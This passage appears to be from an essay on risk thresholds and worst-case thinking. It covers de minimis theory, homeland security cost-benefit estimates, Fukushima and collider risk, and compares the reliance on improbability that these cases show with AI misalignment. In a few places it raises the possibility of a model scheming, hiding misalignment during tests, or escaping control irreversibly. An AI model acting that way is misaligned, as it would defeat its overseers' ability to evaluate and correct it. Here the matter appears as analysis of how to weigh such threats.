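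In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, the philosopher Martin Smith defends a version of the de minimis principle that ignores possibilities that are too abnormal, instead of those that are too improbable. An event can be improbable without being abnormal. For example, any particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but it would not be abnormal if it did. Smith was replying to Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), who made three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* A safety engineer using an abnormality test would still have to decide how abnormal an event must be before it is safe to ignore.

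Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient who accepts a serious side effect because the medicine is worth it has still taken the side effect into account. The argument against thresholds is mostly against leaving risks out of the calculation, so an engineer can still consider a small risk, find that every safeguard costs too much, and accept it. A threshold can also save time, provided someone has checked roughly how much risk it leaves out in total and whether there is a cheap way to reduce that risk.

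### The case against worst-case thinking

Security experts might be expected to favour assuming the worst. But Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, says that his nightmare scenario is people continuing to talk about their nightmare scenarios. He objects that worst-case thinking:

- considers what could go wrong but not the costs and benefits of the decision as a whole;
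- expects anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible;
- can support either side, since a nuclear plant might melt down but a country without one might run short of power;
- rewards ignorance, because what people can imagine takes the place of what they know.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls one cause of this "probability neglect". When a possible outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is. They may then demand a large government response to a small risk. Mueller and Stewart cite Sunstein in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011) and believe that American officials encouraged this after the attacks of September 2001. They estimate that the increase in domestic security spending and its wider economic costs together exceeded $1 trillion over the following decade.

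Some of the neglect of likelihood came from the scoring method. The Department of Homeland Security often gave a potential target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the scores. A target that nobody was expected to attack could therefore score 80 and outrank one with 50 points for vulnerability and consequences and 20 for likelihood. Multiplying the two scores would have given the first target zero.

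Mueller and Stewart used the cost test to ask how many attacks the extra spending would have to prevent. They put the increase in government spending at $75 billion a year and assumed, generously in their view, that it removed 45% of the risk. For attacks that each cause $100 million of damage, the break-even number is

*$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year*

That is more than four a day. For attacks as destructive as those of 2001, which they put at $200 billion, it is about one a year. For a nuclear explosion in a city, at $5 trillion, it is one every 30 years.

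The method is convincing because it does not require a forecast of terrorism. Readers can decide whether four serious attacks a day were likely. The method is less useful for judging individual measures, since it combines good and wasteful ones in a single total. The result also depends on the kind of attack considered, and most of the possible benefit may come from preventing a rare catastrophe. Mueller and Stewart reply that most of the money was spent on smaller threats, such as explosions set off by amateurs.

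Safeguards can also cause harm. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays lead to 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because some people drive instead of flying. The cost *C* has to include those deaths, even though they do not appear in a security budget.

In an interview about *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke defends what he calls possibilistic thinking, or considering how bad an outcome could be as well as how likely it is. People buy life insurance even though they probably won't die today, and others consider them responsible for doing so. In *Possibilistic thinking*, Clarke argues that large disasters are too rare to form a meaningful distribution for estimating probabilities.

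Life insurance is an imperfect example for Clarke's argument, because insurers price it using good records of how often people die, so a buyer can compare the premium with the risk. His point about rare disasters is stronger, because no such records exist for them. But he wants possibilistic thinking to balance probabilities, not replace them, so he disagrees with Schneier less than it first appears.

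Conditional arguments avoid most of Schneier's objections if people use them carefully. Engineers can assume that a threat is real when working out whether a safeguard would stop it, then consider the threat's actual probability when deciding whether to pay for the safeguard. It is a mistake to carry the assumption into that decision. For example, assuming that a model is scheming is a good way to test a monitoring system, but it does not show that the company should spend any amount on monitoring.

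### Testing the conditions

Relying on a threat being unlikely might be reasonable if no adversary is involved, there is good data on how often the threat occurs, several independent arguments lead to the same conclusion, people could recover from the harm, or a safeguard would be very expensive or impossible. The table compares these conditions with the earlier cases.

| Threat | Adversary | Frequency data | Independent arguments | Recoverable harm | Further safeguard |
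|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone intercepts messages | Yes | Poor | No | Rarely | Cheap |
| A hardness assumption fails | Yes | None | A few | Not for recorded traffic | Fairly cheap |
| A large coolant pipe breaks | No | No breaks in about 20,000 reactor-years | Some | If cooling works | Already built |
| A tsunami floods Fukushima | No | Poor | No | No | Some cheap |
| A collider destroys the Earth | No | Cosmic rays | Several | No | None, except not running it |
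| A model is misaligned | Yes, if the threat is real | Poor | Some, but linked | Sometimes | Available but imperfect |

The absence of an adversary matters most, except where the defender controls the probability, as with the odds of guessing a random key.

Misalignment is harder to classify than a natural hazard such as a tsunami. The training process that might produce it is not an adversary, but a scheming model would be. Much of the evidence about misalignment comes from testing the finished model, and a scheming model could hide its misalignment during those tests. The condition therefore has to cover the evidence as well as the threat.

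Fukushima's tsunami risk involved no adversary, but the data were too poor to justify relying on a large tsunami being unlikely. If an event with a constant yearly chance has not happened in *n* years, the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. A record of 400 years with no large tsunami would rule out only rates above about 1 in 130 per year. Anyone who claims a much lower rate needs another reason to believe it, which engineers have for coolant pipes, but TEPCO had nothing comparable for the Japan Trench.

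Several independent arguments can make up for a short track record, as they do to some extent for colliders. Anthropic's four reasons for doubting that its models have pervasive misalignment help less, because at least two of them could fail together.

People can learn from harm they can recover from. A company that uses a model for small research tasks may reasonably rely on serious errors being rare, because it will see the errors and can correct its estimate of how often they happen. The same company should be less willing to rely on the model being unlikely to escape, because the first escape might be irreversible. The argument that a threat is unlikely can therefore be good enough for some uses of a model and not for others.

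The cost of a safeguard is not evidence of how likely the threat is. An engineer should usually add a cheap safeguard even when the threat is very unlikely, as with the safer paint. If there is no safeguard, the alternative is to give up the activity, and the cost test has to include the loss from doing so.

For a collider, suppose that leaving it off would lose $10 billion worth of knowledge, and value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million. Running it is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below

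*$10 billion / ($10 million × 8 billion) = 1 in 8 million*

Ord and colleagues supposed that society might accept a risk of up to 1,000 expected deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, that allows at most a 1 in 8 million chance of killing everyone, and counting future generations would lower the acceptable chance further. A reported risk of 1 in a billion is well below this limit, but their formula, which allows for the argument being flawed, gave 1 in a million, eight times the limit. The decision would then depend almost entirely on two guesses: how likely a flaw is, and how likely disaster is if there is one.
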